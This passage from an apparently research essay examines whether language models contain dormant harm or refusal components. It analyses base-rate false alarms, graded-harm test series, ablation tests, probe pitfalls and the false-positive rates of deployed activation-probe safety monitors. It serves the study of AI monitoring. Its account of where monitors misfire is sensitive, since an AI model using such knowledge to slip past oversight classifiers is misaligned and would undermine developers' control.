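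A limit of 1% still leaves room for many false alarms, as in the earlier example of a simple monitor. Suppose again that one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, and that a component fires on 95% of harmful prompts and 1% of benign ones. Among 100,000 prompts, it would fire on 95 of the 100 harmful prompts and on 999 of the 99,900 benign ones. The probability that a prompt is harmful when the component fires is

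$$\frac{95}{95 + 999} \approx 0.087.$$

The component is right about 9% of the time it fires, even though an on-off signal with these firing rates has an AUC of 0.97. That percentage also depends on how common harm is. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* assumes that 1% of the material an agent reads contains an attack, and at that rate the same component would be right about 49% of the time.

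The two calculations show that dormancy is a demanding basis for monitoring. If one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, a component that never fires on 300 benign prompts could still be wrong ten out of every eleven times it fires. To be right 90% of the time, it would have to fire on no more than about 0.01% of benign prompts, and establishing that would take about 30,000 benign prompts without a single firing.

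### Vary the strength of harm

Comparing clearly harmful prompts with clearly benign ones can't show how a component behaves in between. Researchers could write series of requests that become gradually more harmful and have people rate them. One series might start with how to store bleach, move on to which products are dangerous to mix with it, and end with a request for help poisoning someone with the fumes. For a harm rating $h$, they could then fit the curve

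$$a(h) = a_0 + \frac{a_1 - a_0}{1 + e^{-k(h - h_0)}}.$$

Here $a_0$ is the level on harmless requests, $a_1$ is the level on the most harmful ones, $h_0$ is the midpoint of the rise and $k$ is its steepness. The larger $k$ is, the more the rise resembles a step rather than a slope. Steepness doesn't measure dormancy, since a component could jump suddenly from $a_0 = 4$ to $a_1 = 5$ or rise gradually from $a_0 = 0$.

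Each series needs its own curve, because averaging twenty series that step sharply at different ratings would give what looks like a smooth slope. The ratings may also be unevenly spaced, so the difference between 2 and 3 may not be the same as between 6 and 7. A histogram of activity avoids this problem. With enough prompts at every level of harm, a switch should produce two clusters with little between them, while a graded signal should fill the gap.

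The series should vary the purpose of the request as well as its alarming words. Frank found that the same keyword produced different detection scores in Qwen depending on how the question framed it. Kramár and colleagues generated conversations that could be used for this. Some start innocently and gradually become requests for help with an attack, while others discuss security in a similar way but never become malicious. Recording a component's activation throughout both kinds would show when it starts to respond and whether it also responds in the harmless ones.

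### Test the effect on benign prompts

Researchers then need to find out whether the recorded activity does anything. For a benign prompt $x$ and a component $c$, let $F$ be the refusal score. The component's effect is

$$E(x) = F(x) - F(x;\, c \leftarrow v_0),$$

where the second term is the score after they set the component's output to the reference point at every token. A positive $E$ means that the component was pushing towards refusal, even if the model gives the same answer without it. They should also measure changes in the rest of the reply.

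Measuring the effect also checks the recordings. If a component is silent and the reference point is zero, $E$ must be exactly zero. Any other result means that the recording missed some activity.

To show that an active component is inert, researchers should decide in advance how large an effect they would ignore, then check that the whole confidence interval falls below that size. Finding no statistically significant effect isn't enough, because a small experiment will often miss a real one. Researchers should also remove the component and its likely backups together.

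Researchers could also test the opposite case by taking a component that is inactive on a benign prompt and giving it the activation it has on the matched harmful prompt. This is half of the activation interchange that Frank used. If the model then becomes more likely to refuse, the component can promote refusal but normally doesn't on the benign prompt. That result is the closest thing to direct evidence of a dormant refusal component. If nothing changes, the component may detect harm without contributing to refusal.

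### Why don't harm probes settle the question?

Probes can often separate harmful prompts from benign ones almost perfectly, which shows that the model's activations contain enough information to distinguish the two groups. But the model may not use that information, and the activity on benign prompts may be high. High probe accuracy therefore doesn't establish that the model contains a harm detector that switches on when needed.

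A probe can score well even when its labels are meaningless. Frank reports that probes for politically sensitive content can reach 100% accuracy, but so can probes trained on the same prompts with shuffled labels. A residual-stream vector in Llama 3.1 8B, for example, has 4,096 numbers, so a probe trained on only a few hundred prompts has enough adjustable weights to fit almost any division of those prompts into two groups.

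A better test trains the probe on all but one category of content and tests it on the category left out. Under this test, Frank's political probes kept an accuracy of 91% to 100%, while the shuffled ones fell to chance. The information was therefore real, but it didn't determine what the models did. In four models, such probes reached 94% to 99% at the best layer. Yet in a sample of Chinese replies, 94% of those from Qwen2.5 7B contained propaganda, while 88% of those from GLM-4 9B contained accurate answers. Similar information about a topic can evidently accompany very different behaviour. (These results concern political content, so they illustrate the problem rather than measure it for harm.)

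A harm probe may also respond to the wording of a request. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026), which tests probes on matched harmful and harmless requests, cites earlier work in which classifiers using only short runs of words were competitive with activation probes. In that work, probes also failed when researchers changed the text in controlled ways, and fired on difficult benign prompts. A text-only classifier is therefore an essential control. If it performs as well as the probe, the probe's accuracy is no evidence that the model has identified the user's intent.

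*Safety Beyond the Interface*, the study of Llama 3.1 8B with F1 scores of up to 99%, doesn't include this control. It concludes that information about harm is linearly separable in the model's activations, meaning that a weighted sum of them could distinguish harmful prompts from benign ones. But its probe is a six-layer network with 12.6 million parameters, which can compute distinctions that no weighted sum could. In its best result, the probe caught 98.5% of harmful prompts, and 99.7% of the prompts it flagged were harmful. If half of the test prompts were harmful, it wrongly flagged about 0.3% of the benign ones. With the same error rates and a more realistic one harmful prompt in 1,000, only about a quarter of the prompts it flagged would be harmful.

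Some probes read activations that wouldn't occur in an ordinary conversation. *Prompted to Discriminate* adds a 29-token instruction after the user's message, asking the model to classify the message, and reads the activations at the end of the instruction. This improves detection, and it runs on a side branch of the computation, so the model can generate its normal reply without the added instruction. But the result is less relevant to dormancy, because a model might represent harm strongly when asked to look for it and hardly at all when asked for a translation.

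### False alarms on real traffic

Developers have much better samples of ordinary traffic than academic researchers, and two of them published relevant figures in January 2026. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a system Anthropic built to detect attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A linear probe reads Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations throughout every exchange. When the probe's score passes a threshold, a separate classifier examines the exchange, and the system combines both scores to decide whether to block it.

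The researchers ran this system in the background on real traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, and the whole system would have refused 0.05%. These figures cover all traffic, including harmful requests. Even if 1% of exchanges were harmful and the probe caught every one, it would still have fired on about 4.5% of benign exchanges at the threshold they chose.

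The 5.5% alarm rate was acceptable because an alarm only triggers a closer look. A higher threshold would have lowered the rate, so it isn't a fixed property of the signal. The probe's design suggests that brief activity on harmless text is common enough to matter. During training, the probe averages scores over 16 tokens, because a single token with an unusually high activation could otherwise flag a whole exchange. The probe worked best when it read every layer, so the useful information doesn't seem to be confined to one part of the model.

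The final refusal rate is lower than the 0.38% increase in refusals that *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported for an earlier system in a sample of 5,000 conversations. Some of the improvement may come from differences in traffic or thresholds, since Cunningham and colleagues report a refusal rate of only 0.073% for the earlier design in their own comparison.

Kramár and colleagues report separate false-positive rates for different kinds of benign prompt. The short coding prompts come at least partly from real users, and the long ones have whole code repositories added. The look-alikes are harmless security requests that resemble attacks. For comparison, the last row shows results for Gemini 2.5 Flash when asked directly to classify the prompts.

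| Detector | Short coding prompts | Long coding prompts | Short look-alikes | Multi-turn look-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 1.2% | 6.7% | 11.5% |
| Probe designed by an automated search | 0.1% | 1.7% | 5.4% | 6.6% |
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 1.1% | 0.5% | 11.4% | 8.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier | 0.3% | 0.7% | 14.1% | 19.7% |

The selected probe fired about ten times as often on short look-alikes as on short coding prompts. A study that sampled only ordinary prompts would have made it look almost inactive, and one that used only look-alikes would have exaggerated how often it fires in practice. The multi-turn results are imprecise because they apparently come from only 61 conversations, since every percentage is a multiple of 1/61. With a sample that small, the selected probe's true firing rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 22%.

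The difference in false-positive rates between ordinary prompts and look-alikes is partly deliberate. When choosing thresholds, Kramár and colleagues gave a false alarm on ordinary prompts 25 times the weight of one on look-alikes. Developers can also accept more false alarms on all kinds of prompts. Anthropic set a wider safety margin for Claude Fable 5 than for earlier models, so its classifiers block more requests that are probably benign in order to be more confident of catching harmful ones. False-positive rates therefore depend on a developer's priorities as well as on the model's internal activity. Measuring the distribution of raw scores on the same traffic would separate these two influences.
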